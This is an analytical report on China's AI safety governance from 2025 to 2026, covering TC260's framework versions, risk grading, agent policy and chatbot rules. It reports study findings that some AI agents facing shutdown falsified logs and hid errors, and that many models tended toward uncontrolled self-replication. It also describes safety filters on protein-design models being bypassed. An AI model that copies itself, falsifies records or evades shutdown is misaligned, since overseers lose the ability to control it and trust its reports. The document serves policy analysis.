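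CnAISDA's connection to the state was unclear at first. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister and its most prominent advocate, wrote that it had government support. Huo Fupeng, head of a centre under the NDRC, became the first official to confirm this publicly when he spoke at the association's session in Shanghai in July 2025.

The founding initiative goes further than the companies' pledge. In it, the members call for a scientific consensus on red lines and for the means to stop dangerous models from spreading. In the English text, reproduced by Singer and colleagues, they also call for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese text mentions only early warning (预警) about such systems, without thresholds, so foreign readers received a firmer proposal than Chinese readers did.

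Open-weight release also makes it hard to stop dangerous models from spreading. In an article marking the launch, Fu accepted that open-source models may be easier to misuse but argued that their transparency makes problems easier to find. Transparency can help people find flaws in a model, but it does not help with a model whose dangerous abilities are already known.

### What the association has done since

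CnAISDA's first major event was a three-hour session on development and safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, warned there that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

CAICT and other members also released a new version of the companies' pledge, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). It adds a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, and companies now pledge in the sixth to assess and prevent misuse of AI in high-risk situations. But the sixth no longer mentions agents, embodied AI or "uncontrollable elements", a phrase that was the original's only explicit reference to loss of control. This weakened the pledge on loss of control in the same week that Zheng and others were warning about it.

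*Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an October 2025 AI Frontiers article by Singer and colleagues, reports that DeepSeek was absent from this second round. The absence may mean little, because research institutions launched the new text and Concordia AI describes the five new companies as joining the original 17.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a member of the association, did the most substantial technical work that month. It and Concordia AI published a risk management framework that sets red lines and early warning indicators for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. The two organisations then tested 18 leading models against those red lines and indicators. Their framework is much closer to a set of capability thresholds than anything in TC260's framework or the companies' pledge, but it is not binding, and the laboratory did the work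 under its own name.

AI Frontiers judged that CnAISDA had by October 2025 taken "little substantive action" against risks that could affect the whole world. Its later activity also centres on dialogue. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) describes a meeting that the association organised in Shanghai on 18 July 2026. More than 70 people attended, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore and India. The computer scientist Andrew Yao presented Tsinghua's work on automated safety tests and warned of misuse, loss of control over long tasks and the erosion of people's ability to think. The programme suggests that the members are gaining expertise in testing, but the association still describes itself as a platform for dialogue and cooperation.

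Such a platform needs foreign partners. In March 2025 the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts trade with listed organisations. The listing makes technical cooperation with BAAI, one of the association's main members, legally risky for Americans, though it does not forbid conversation.

### The Shanghai action plan and the proposed organisation

According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, Premier Li Qiang opened the conference in 2025, and Xi first attended it in 2026. Li said that AI should always remain under human control and proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI.

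The conference also released a Global AI Governance Action Plan. The text in Xinhua's *Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opens by describing AI as an international public good that brings "unprecedented risks and challenges", the phrase Xi used in April. The plan contains 13 proposals, and on safety it recommends risk assessment and emergency response, a global framework for sharing information about threats, more research on how models reach their outputs, and shared platforms for tests that several countries would recognise. It also proposes safety guidelines for open-source communities.

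With mutual recognition, a model tested for weapons risks in Shanghai would not need the same test again in London, but countries would first have to agree on the tests and trust each other's laboratories. Concordia AI notes that the plan appeared in the conference's name rather than the central government's and identifies no government body to carry it out.

The proposed World AI Cooperation Organization had high-level backing but hardly any detail. State media reported that it would tentatively be based in Shanghai and would promote cooperation on innovation, inclusive development that narrows the gap between rich and poor countries, and coordinated governance. Only the last of these aims clearly includes safety. At a meeting with ministers and officials from more than 30 countries and international bodies, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu invited other countries to help design the organisation.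 The discussion centred on access to AI. The question of ratifying a founding agreement did not arise until late 2026.

### Safety in the "AI+" Opinions

A month after the conference, the State Council issued the "AI+" Opinions, its order to spread AI through the economy. Safety is a subordinate part of them. "Upholding security and controllability" is one of their four basic principles, according to *Establishing a Multi-Party Co-Governance Pattern to Promote the Safe and Orderly Development* (2025), a commentary in the science ministry's newspaper, Science and Technology Daily. CAICT summarises the passage on governance as a call to improve safety capabilities and move quickly towards flexible oversight by several parties.

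Like CAICT in 2018, the State Council wants to use AI for security. Science and Technology Daily mentions smart policing, emergency response and using intelligent platforms to review online content.

The commentary uses "uncontrollability" to describe models that nobody can explain, that attackers can mislead or that invent facts. Its examples do not include an AI system that resists its operators. The newspaper calls the risks "stage-specific challenges" that technical progress will resolve. CAICT's 2018 white paper was similarly optimistic, but Zheng's warning in July was not. A provincial official with orders to put AI into schools, hospitals and factories would find the newspaper's view much easier to work with than Zheng's.

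## The second version of the framework, September 2025

The second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework came out on 15 September 2025, about three weeks after the State Council told officials to spread AI through the economy. Framework 2.0 added a third class of risk, a fifth principle, a scheme for grading risks and an appendix on trustworthy AI. TC260 and its partners also wrote more about weapons, open-weight models, jobs and loss of control than they had a year earlier.

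### Why TC260 revised the text after a year

The drafters say in the preface that AI had advanced "beyond expectation". According to Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, an article in the state-run China Daily, they cite the arrival of powerful reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. They also cite the open release of small, efficient models, which let many more people run a capable system themselves. A better reasoner can give more competent help with a dangerous task, and a model on someone's own computer can give that help without the developer noticing.

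Framework 2.0 also arranges its safety guidelines differently. The 2024 version addressed four groups of people, whereas the new one follows an AI system through its life, as SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains. Geopolitechs counts more than 30 measures across four stages:

- **Research and development:** for example, a way to return to an earlier version of a model.
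- **Deployment:** checks for weaknesses in tools from other companies.
- **Operation:** logs, and watermarks on AI output.
- **Use:** advice against entering sensitive data or relying on AI too much.

A hospital that buys a model can now look up what to do at the stage it has reached. But several companies may take part in the same stage, and they have to work out which of them should act.

Geopolitechs calls the first version a "declaration" and the second an "instruction manual". This slightly understates how practical the first version was, since some of its guidelines were already quite concrete.

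### Derivative risks

The new class, derivative risks (衍生安全风险), covers the wider effects of AI on society and the environment. Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology, and application risks come mostly from a particular failure or misuse, but derivative risks can arise even when every product works as intended. For example, millions of pupils may learn less if they get correct answers from a chatbot.

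TC260 warns in general terms that reliance on AI could erode "independent learning, research, and creative capacity". It also warns that people may become emotionally dependent on products that imitate human conversation, and that this dependence can influence their behaviour. On the environment, it says that the "disorderly construction" of computing infrastructure uses up electricity, land and water faster.

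The new version keeps a sentence on employment similar to the vague one from 2024, but the passage is now much blunter. TC260 adds that capital, technology and data are gaining in importance, that the value of labour is falling as a result, and that this brings "a marked decline in demand for traditional labor". Sheehan and Singer treat this as one of the version's main advances.

A standards committee can specify how a company should label AI output, but it can't do much about falling demand for labour, because other parts of government handle wages, retraining and unemployment benefits. The passage is also in tension with the AI+ Opinions, which had just directed those other parts of government to put AI into as many industries as they could. It is probably most useful to officials who worry about jobs, who can now cite a document that the CAC guided.

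### Weapons knowledge

Framework 2.0 warns of a "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. "Loss of control" here means that dangerous knowledge reaches the wrong people, not that an AI system escapes human control. Analysts usually classify this passage under CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) risks, although the wording that Jiang and Sheehan and Singer quote includes missiles and omits radiological weapons.

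TC260 had already warned in 2024 that AI could help non-experts make such weapons. The new version explains how. Developers train models on very broad collections of text, which may include the basic science behind these weapons. Some systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software looks up documents and gives them to the model to use in its answer. Extremists or terrorists could draw on both the training material and the retrieved documents. Sheehan and Singer say this may be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that modern training inevitably takes in dual-use knowledge.

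As in 2024, one of the countermeasures is to keep sensitive data about these weapons out of the training set. This doesn't address retrieval, because a model trained without any papers on nerve agents can still summarise one that the software finds. To prevent this, a company would have to control which documents the system can reach, or check its answers.

Filters are also less reliable than the countermeasure implies. AI Safety in China describes how researchers at Peking University and other institutions tested AI models that design proteins. The team built a benchmark from 429 toxins and viral proteins known from experiments, then tried to get the models to reproduce harmful sequences. Up to 70 percent of the attempts succeeded despite the models' safety filters. These models are specialised scientific tools, so the figure is weak evidence about chatbots, but a company designing medicines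 would use tools of this kind.

Other parts of the Chinese state have been slower to address the subject. The government's arms control white paper flags the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals, but AI Safety in China notes that the white paper omits the other ways AI could help people build weapons of mass destruction.

### Open-weight models

In 2024, TC260 recommended open-source release as a way to secure China's supply of technology, without mentioning misuse. Framework 2.0 contains what Sheehan and Singer call the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models.

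The framework says that defects can spread from a base model to the products built on it, as TC260 had already warned in 2024. It also says that open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". For instance, criminals could take a capable chatbot and train it further until it no longer refuses to write malware.

The countermeasure addresses only the first of these. TC260 says developers should do more to assess how security flaws spread from foundation models and open-source models. Sheehan and Singer understandably find this unsatisfying. Such an assessment may find a backdoor that nobody intended, but it doesn't address criminals who deliberately remove a model's safeguards.

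In the same months, a team at South China University of Technology was working on that problem. It trained models to answer harmful questions with something harmless and irrelevant, such as instructions for making coffee when a user asks how to build a bomb. If an attacker then trains the model to obey harmful requests, it loses its general ability to follow instructions, which makes it much less useful. AI Safety in China reports that the method beat other approaches on several benchmarks. The committee could have gone further than "assessment" by asking developers to try defences of this kind before publishing a model's weights.

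TC260 may have held back because open models had become a Chinese success and existing rules largely leave their release unregulated. Some of the people who advise on those rules were still uneasy. In an article in *Science* that autumn, a group including the lead drafters of two unofficial AI law proposals and a DeepSeek employee acknowledged possible "extreme risks" from the misuse of open-source models and suggested "a more cautious approach" for frontier models.

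### The fifth principle and the sudden "leap"

The second version keeps the first version's four principles and adds a fifth, "trusted application, preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控), which also appears in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, explained in a commentary that the fifth principle is meant to keep AI firmly under human control and guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival and development.

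The heading uses 失控, which TC260 had reserved in 2024 for ordinary breakdowns, rather than its separate term for a future AI that breaks away from people. The principle can therefore cover both a delivery robot that ignores its stop button and a system that competes with humanity for power. A company could claim to have followed the principle by showing only that it had dealt with the robot.

The scenario's steps from acquiring resources to seeking power are the same as in 2024, but they may now follow a sudden, unexpected "leap" in intelligence. TC260 still writes only that the scenario "cannot be excluded".

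The word "leap" matters because sudden gains in ability call for different safeguards than gradual ones. If abilities grow gradually, a regulator can test each new model, watch the trend and tighten the rules as the danger gets closer. Xi's request in April 2025 for monitoring and early warning suits this case. If abilities can jump, even the last test before the jump can miss the danger, so controls have to be in place before there is any sign of trouble. TC260 doesn't give evidence that such a leap is likely, and researchers disagree about it. But the committee admitted that it hadn't expected the previous year's progress.

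Researchers can test some of the steps in the scenario. *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, a study by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, put 21 language models in situations where copying themselves might seem useful, such as when a service was overloaded or the agent's computing resources were being cut. The study divided self-replication into four stages: recognising a need to act, forming the intention to replicate, making the copy and checking that the copy has achieved its aim. More than half of the models showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. This suggests that self-replication, an item on TC260's list, is no longer only a distant prospect, and that a model can do it without a leap in intelligence or any self-awareness. But the laboratory designed the situations to invite this behaviour, so the result doesn't mean that such models often copy themselves in ordinary use.

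### The principles for trustworthy AI

An appendix, "Fundamental Principles for Trustworthy AI", lists human control first. It calls on developers to build human control into the "critical stages" of an AI system so that people keep the final decision. It also covers aligning AI with human values.

TC260 also proposes circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. A circuit breaker stops an AI system automatically when it crosses some limit, and one-click control lets a person stop it at once. Both are a clear improvement on the first version, which contained only one sentence about emergency measures against loss of control.

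These switches work best on a system that runs in one place under one operator. If a model has already copied itself to another company's servers, the switch stops only the original. If the developer has published the weights, thousands of people may be running the model, and no switch reaches them all. Someone also has to notice the problem in time, and the list of dangerous behaviours that Jiang quotes still omits deception.

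Keeping the final decision with people can also make a system less safe. A doctor can review a diagnosis before acting on it, but equipment on a power network sometimes has to isolate a fault within a fraction of a second, too quickly for a person to approve each action. In such cases, human control has to mean that people set the limits beforehand and can take over afterwards. It therefore matters a lot which stages count as critical.

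### Where the bottom line now lies

Framework 2.0's main sentence on the security bottom line covers the same three interests as the 2024 version. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), a report in Science and Technology Daily, summarises it as a call for a secure environment for innovation that guards against threats to "national security, public interest, and individual rights". The fifth principle adds another interest by stating that trustworthy applications should avoid "uncontrollable risks to human survival and development".

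Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, connected the two in a commentary that the CAC published on its website. According to Jiang, Wang called the new version a "major leap" in the logic of governance because its core aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control. Wang wrote that the framework is meant to hold the bottom line of national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. He also argued that it extends AI safety beyond familiar subjects such as harmful content to the structure of society and the conduct of science.

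This is a much bigger claim than Xi's account of bottom-line thinking, which was about dangers that could derail China's national rejuvenation. A threat to humanity's survival would also concern people in every other country, so foreign governments may find it easier to discuss a bottom line against that threat than one that protects the Party's hold on power.

Wang's list is also narrower than TC260's sentence in that it leaves out individual rights. The leak of one patient's medical records crosses the line under the framework's wording, but probably would not under Wang's list. His version is closer to Xi's idea of a few risks so serious that the state must prevent them. It would be easier to apply because fewer incidents would count, but it would give ordinary users less protection.

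The CAC would hardly have published this reading if it objected to it, but the reading was still an expert's explanation and not a statement by the regulator. Wang's employer, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also had its own position, having published red lines for deception and self-replication with Concordia AI two months earlier. However, Hong's commentary supports the same reading. He considered the attention to extreme risks one of the most important changes, and wrote that the new version had brought existential risks "into policy considerations". Sheehan and Singer treat such explainers as useful but imperfect evidence of how the state will carry out the framework.

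### How risk grading works

The 2024 framework recommended grading AI systems but didn't explain how. Framework 2.0 sets out three things to consider:

- **Where the system is used.** A mistake in a video game matters less than the same mistake in an operating theatre.
- **How capable it is**, which the framework calls its level of intelligence.
- **How widely it is deployed.** A fault in a popular product reaches more people.

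The result is one of five levels, which SESEC translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious risk.

The levels are meant to match safeguards to risk, so that a harmless product doesn't face the same requirements as a dangerous one. TC260 calls on the regulators of each sector to adapt the scheme, so a given level may require different things in a bank and in a school. For example, an education regulator could require a low-risk app only to label AI output and advise users. For moderate and considerable risks, it could add logs, regular tests and a way to return to an earlier version. At the top two levels, it could require that a person can overrule the system and that staff have practised shutting it down. Framework 2.0 includes all of these safeguards, but their assignment to levels here is only an illustration.

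Deciding on the level is harder. Suppose 30 million pupils use a tutoring app that explains homework and chats with them. Education is a fairly sensitive setting because the users are children, who may come to depend on the app or stop thinking for themselves. The chatbot is moderately capable, and its reach is enormous.

A provincial grid company might use a model that only predicts demand and recommends which power stations to switch on. A dozen engineers would use it, but a bad recommendation at the wrong moment could contribute to a blackout that reaches hospitals.

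The third case is a frontier model that its developer is still testing and hasn't released. The table gives each system an invented score from 1 to 5 on each dimension, where 5 is the most worrying. It converts the scores into a level in two ways, one using the average and the other using the worst score.

| System | Where used | Capability | Deployment | Level by average | Level by worst score |
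| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tutoring app | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3.7, major | 5, extremely serious |
| Grid model | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2.7, considerable | 5, extremely serious |
| Unreleased frontier model | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2.3, moderate | 5, extremely serious |

Averaging the scores ranks a homework app above a model that could help cause a blackout, which few people would accept. Using the worst score puts all three systems at the top, so the grading no longer distinguishes them. The framework leaves the choice of method to judgment, but a sensible one would probably fall between these two, for instance by giving more weight to the setting.

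Even the individual scores are debatable. The grid model gets a 1 for deployment if that means the number of users, but a 5 if it means the number of people who depend on the result, because the model serves a whole province. The higher score raises its average from 2.7 to 4, which is major risk. Capability is also hard to score. The grid model has very little knowledge compared with a chatbot, but it would become more dangerous, though no more intelligent, if the company let it operate switches by itself instead of advising engineers.

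The unreleased model is the most troubling of the three. It has no public users or field of application yet, so two of the three dimensions lower its grade, even though it may be the most capable system in the country. The filing rules have a similar gap. Anyone who took the "leap" in the loss-of-control scenario seriously would want capability alone to justify a high grade.

The CAC described the grading scheme modestly, saying in its release notice that the drafters were "exploring risk grading methods". Sheehan and Singer call the scheme "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". TC260 soon began work on a formal grading standard, and in April 2026 AI Safety in China reported that grading was still among the committee's priorities for the year. State media reported that the third version, in September 2026, put more emphasis on matching measures to the level of risk.

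### A guide to coming standards, or only words

In an October 2025 analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Sheehan and Singer read Framework 2.0 mainly as a guide to the technical standards, and possibly the regulations, that China will write next. They base this reading partly on the timing of the release. TC260 presented the document at a domestic cybersecurity event a week before the United Nations General Assembly. At the UN meetings, China instead announced a fairly vague initiative on international cooperation in spreading AI.

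Sheehan and Singer also explain why standards matter so much to Beijing. China wants to spread AI quickly while controlling its dangers, and its policy advisers believe that standards and model evaluations can help it do both. Standards are also easier than laws to revise often and to write with the companies concerned. Framework 2.0 accordingly recommends a system for assessing AI safety. Standards can only require reliable tests that already exist, however, and Sheehan and Singer point out that the science of measuring AI risks is immature everywhere and that China's evaluations of frontier risks lag behind those in the United States.

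Later events give their forecast some support. Work on the labelling rules had begun before the first version came out, but TC260 opened the drafting of the grading standard just after it published the principles. The committee's list for 2026 also includes the safety of AI services that imitate human interaction, a subject close to the warning about emotional dependence. Outlook India reports that by September 2026 the state had begun drafting a mandatory standard for AI agents. This does not prove that the framework caused the standards, because the same committee writes both and the framework may describe work its members already planned to do. In either case, the framework can help a company guess what regulators will ask for next year.

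The first reason for scepticism is that Framework 2.0 is voluntary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists it among initiatives that offer "non-binding guidance". TC260's recommendation of a circuit breaker does not oblige any company to install one, and officials give up almost nothing by publishing a warning about human survival. A sceptic would judge the state by what it does when it has to make trade-offs, and there is little record of it acting on extreme risks in those cases.

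TC260's guide to AI emergencies is the evidence hardest to reconcile with Sheehan and Singer's argument. It came out on 22 September 2025, one week after Framework 2.0, and deals with the kind of situation in which a circuit breaker would be useful. The guide covers harmful content, data security and cyberattacks. Companies rate the severity of an incident by the importance of the services or data affected, the business loss and the harm to society. The highest level includes AI misinformation on a scale that threatens national security. AI Safety in China found that the guide briefly mentions AI-driven cyberattacks but does not mention loss of control. A developer whose model copied itself to an outside server would therefore have to report the incident under a category meant for something else.

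One innocent explanation is that the guide was probably mostly finished before its drafters saw the final framework. The newsletter also predicts that the guide will be useful later, because companies will by then have response teams, drills and a way to reach regulators. Most of what a company needs to suspend a chatbot that spreads false news would also help it suspend one that is attacking a network.

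A major state-affiliated think tank accepted in a later report that highly general AI could escape control, but it ranked the problem as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. That judgment about probability is defensible, but the ranking is quite far from Wang's bottom line, which places humanity's survival beside national security. Sheehan and Singer judge that in October 2025 China still gave more weight to development than to risk "in both rhetoric and practice".

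## Law and rules for AI agents, October 2025 to August 2026

Six weeks after TC260 published Framework 2.0, China's legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. By the end of August 2026, ministries had issued binding rules on companion chatbots and a policy on AI agents, and standards bodies had begun work on a mandatory safety standard for agents. These texts differ widely in legal force.

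| Text | Status at the end of August 2026 | Legal force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Law, but its duties fall on the state |
| 15th Five-Year Plan | Covers 2026 to 2030 | Directs officials |
| AI ethics review measures | Final text issued 2 April 2026 | Binding on universities, research institutes and companies |
| Companion chatbot measures | In force since 15 July 2026 | Binding on providers |
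| Policy on AI agents | Issued 8 May 2026 | Directs officials; no penalties for companies |
| Agent identity documents | Announced 26 June 2026 | Voluntary, but one part is due to become mandatory |
| Agent safety standard | Project approved, text in drafting | Binding once in force |
| MIIT's safety benchmark | Under construction | None |

### The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

On 28 October 2025, the legislature's Standing Committee amended the Cybersecurity Law for the first time since it took effect in 2017. NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China* lists the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission as one of two principal drafters. The CAC's director also heads that office, so the regulator was close to the drafting.

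Under the new Article 20, the state will support AI research, training data and computing power. It will also improve ethical standards and strengthen risk monitoring, risk assessment and safety supervision, according to Xinhua's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025). AI Safety in China points out that the article sits in the law's chapter on support and promotion and creates no new obligations for developers. But the CAC can now cite a law when it asks for money or staff to monitor AI.

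The higher fines in the same amendment matter more to companies. Laney Zhang of the Law Library of Congress reports that the maximum rose from 100,000 to 2 million yuan (about $286,000) for an ordinary network operator that neglects its cybersecurity duties with grave consequences, such as a large data leak. The maximum for operators of critical infrastructure rose from 1 million to 10 million yuan. A company with an online chatbot is normally a network operator, so a leak of its users' conversations could bring the higher fine. The fines probably would not apply if the chatbot helped someone design a poison, because they are for cybersecurity failures.

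The amendment also widens the law's reach abroad, from attacks on China's critical infrastructure to any activity that endangers China's cybersecurity. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese server, the company could in principle face legal responsibility, and sanctions if the damage was grave. But legislators had human attackers in mind, and it is unclear how these provisions apply when nobody told the agent to attack.

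Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) links the amendment to a shift towards regulating AI sector by sector. AI Safety in China likewise sees a strategy of adding AI provisions to existing laws instead of passing a separate AI law.

The 15th Five-Year Plan gives officials similar instructions. The Party's Central Committee adopted its recommendations for the plan five days before the amendment. In them, it asked for better laws, policies, application rules and ethical guidelines for AI, and listed AI among the emerging fields in which China should build up its national security capacity. A five-year plan can affect budgets and promotions, but these passages don't require companies to do anything specific.

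### The agent policy of May 2026

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued a policy on AI agents, partly to promote them. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) places the policy within the AI+ campaign, under which the State Council wants more than 70 percent adoption of new smart devices and agents by 2027.

In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026), an official said AI agents also need rules because they act with great autonomy and hold extensive permissions, which leads to privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and "behavioral loss-of-control" (行为失控). The official named "holding firmly to security bottom lines" (守牢安全底线) as one of four ideas behind the policy.

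In the Chinese text, which Sinocism prints beside an English translation, the agencies call the safety, reliability and trustworthiness of agents a "bottom-line requirement" (底线要求) for development. This differs slightly from TC260's usage. TC260 had described the bottom line through the interests that AI must not harm, while the agencies apply it to qualities that the product itself must have from research through to sale, which are easier to turn into a technical standard.

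The agencies also promise clear bottom lines and red lines. Some government advisers had already asked for red lines at the Boao Forum, an annual conference in Hainan. Ji reports in *Job fears, security risks spark call for Chinese government ‘red lines’* that Xue Lan of Tsinghua University proposed clear red lines for AI applications, and that the former State Council official Jiang Xiaojuan wanted careful scrutiny of AI that merely replaces workers. The policy's chapter on safety doesn't list any red lines, so developers still have to find them in other rules.

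#### Loss of control as an engineering problem

The agencies list "operational loss of control" among the security risks of agents, alongside data poisoning, privacy leaks, system vulnerabilities and tampering with algorithms. Treating loss of control as a security risk makes more sense than listing it under ethical risks, as TC260 did in 2024, because engineers can do something about it. The agencies ask for research on managing permissions, detecting attacks, controlling behaviour and testing agents.

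They don't define the term. It would presumably cover an agent that deletes a customer's records while cleaning up a disk, or one that ignores an order to stop. Neither requires self-awareness or a sudden leap in intelligence, so the idea is much more modest than the framework's scenario.

The agencies also want better ways to discover, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. Suppose a company uses an agent to send invoices, and the agent starts opening payroll files. Monitoring software has to detect that payroll isn't part of the task. A person or another program then intervenes, for example by pausing the agent or reducing its permissions. The system blocks the next harmful action, such as a bank transfer. To recover, the company restores any files the agent changed. Recovery is often the hardest part because a backup can't recall an email that a competitor has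 already read.

The agencies present the four abilities as a research aim, in a passage on improving the tools for building agents, and attach no deadline or penalty. A Reuters report in The Standard overstates the text when it says the rules "require" these abilities of developers. They are better understood as a sign of what later standards may demand.

#### Who makes the final decision

The agencies divide decisions into three kinds: those only the user may make, those the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. Users keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them, and the agent must stay within what the user authorised.

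Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* lists practical questions, such as whether an agent may make payments, delete files, approve loans or control industrial equipment. A sensible travel-booking agent might compare flights by itself, ask before booking one, and leave any loan for the holiday to the customer. The agencies haven't assigned any of these actions to a category, so for now each developer decides which category they belong in.

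A right to the final decision also gives people less control if they stop reading what they approve, as they soon will if an agent asks for permission 100 times a day. But an agent that asks only twice a day will do most of its work unseen.

The right to know is weak in a different way, because the user may depend on the agent's own account of what it did. In an experiment described by AI Safety in China, researchers at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile put ten frontier models in dilemmas where an agent could finish its task only by doing something malicious. Eight of the models misbehaved more than 65 percent of the time. Agents that expected to be shut down sometimes falsified logs and hid errors. The researchers designed the dilemmas to provoke such behavior, but the results are still a good reason to keep records that the agent can't edit. The agencies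 suggest using blockchain and similar technologies for this purpose in key applications.

#### Strict rules for sensitive sectors

The policy also applies risk grading to agents. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and the sector's regulator will decide where companies may use agents and can require filing, testing and recalls. For everyday entertainment and office work, the agencies rely mainly on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

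The two criteria are setting and potential impact. Framework 2.0 had a third, the system's capability, which this passage doesn't mention. An office agent that is very good at breaking into computers could therefore fall into the lighter category, unless officials counted that skill as part of its potential impact.

Geopolitechs sums up the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". It adds that many Chinese experts find American fears about runaway agents overstated, because the feared scenarios assume unlimited resources and permissions. These experts argue that in practice people can cap an agent's computing power and spending, restrict its access and switch it off.

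### From guiding documents to a mandatory standard

TC260 had been preparing the technical side since the spring. According to AI Safety in China, the committee published a 90-page report identifying 11 threats across an agent's perception, planning, memory and actions. Most are near-term problems, such as leaked data, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to the next. TC260 also proposed limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to step in. It recommended eight new standards and gave six priority for the next one or two years, starting with a general security framework for agents.

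One proposal from the committee's spring meetings shows what such a standard might contain. SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) describes a draft on how agents handle data. If an agent summarised a medical record and stored the summary in its memory, the summary would need the same protection as the record. The draft could also require two-fold human checks in high-impact situations, such as automated operations in critical infrastructure. Such a standard would give the May policy a testable counterpart, at least for data.

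On 26 June 2026 SAC, the national standards administration, announced seven identity documents for AI agents under the number GB/Z 185-2026. They cover the general architecture, identity codes, identity management, and how agents describe themselves, find each other, interact and use tools. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) explains that SAC issues guiding documents like these in fast-moving fields to build agreement before it settles on a formal standard. SAC plans to make the identity code mandatory after pilot tests. Foreign companies might then need a Chinese identifier for every agent they operate in China.

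An identity code works somewhat like a car's number plate. If an agent places fraudulent orders, investigators can use the code to trace it to a company, but the code doesn't make the agent any safer. It helps least in the worst case, when an agent copies itself to another server, because the agent would be unlikely to register the copy.

The mandatory safety standard would have much more force. On 29 July 2026, Chinese standard setters published draft safety requirements for how agents interact with each other and with outside tools. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) reports that officials had recently approved a project for a mandatory national standard. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters the standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

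The law would require companies to meet that standard, whereas the circuit breakers in Framework 2.0 are voluntary. But approval of a project only starts the drafting, during which a standard can lose its strictest provisions, as TC260's chatbot test lost its clause on deception and self-copying. The committee still considered agents important enough to give them their own annex in the framework's third version that September.

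### Companion chatbots, ethics reviews and a benchmark

The rules on companion chatbots show how quickly the CAC can act on a risk it considers urgent. In September 2025, TC260 warned in Framework 2.0 that people could become emotionally dependent on products that imitate human conversation. The CAC published draft rules in December and issued the final measures with four other agencies on 10 April 2026. They took effect on 15 July.

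The warning came before the draft, so this case is better evidence of the framework's influence than the labelling rules are. It is still not conclusive, because the CAC could have had both in mind from the start.

*New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen Chunyou, 2026) lists the measures' aims as national security, the public interest, and the lawful rights and interests of citizens and organisations. TC260's sentence on the bottom line covers the same interests, so the measures turn part of the bottom line into law for one kind of product.

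They apply to services that imitate a person's character and offer continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises the main duties as content controls, safety assessments, measures against addiction, and extra protection for minors and elderly users. AI Safety in China compared the final text with the draft and found that the CAC had tightened the rules for children:

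- Providers may not offer minors virtual partners, virtual family members or similar intimate relationships.
- They need a parent's consent for users under 14.
- They must offer several modes for minors of different ages, where the draft had asked for one.

Other parts became easier for companies. Educational tutoring bots and productivity assistants are now exempt, so a homework app could fall outside the rules even if some pupils grew attached to it. The draft had required a person to take over the conversation in high-risk situations, such as when a user talked about suicide. The final text requires only "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact. The CAC gave up a concrete form of human control when it proved expensive, since a service with millions of users would need a lot of trained staff to take over every such conversation.

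The ethics review measures from MIIT and nine other institutions apply earlier in a product's development. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees that review AI projects before they proceed, and some high-risk projects need another review by experts. The draft had required committees only "where conditions permit", but the ministries removed that exception. The reviews partly fill a gap in the filing system, which doesn't cover unreleased experimental models. How well they do so depends on what the reviewers look for, and CAICT and another institute still had to write the supporting standards on risk assessment and reviewers' skills.

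MIIT's safety benchmark is less of an advance. In July 2026 a research centre under the ministry invited companies and experts to help build it, as Richard Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. The centre wants to test generative AI for content safety, alignment with values, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Its methods will include trying to bypass a system's safeguards and fuzzing, which feeds the system many unusual inputs to make it fail.

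The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as TC260's chatbot test, so the centre may well have borrowed the list. None of the six dimensions covers hacking, biological weapons or loss of control, so passing would be little evidence that an agent is safe to leave unsupervised. A common test would still help buyers compare products, and the centre could add tests for dangerous capabilities later.

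### Xi's speech in Shanghai

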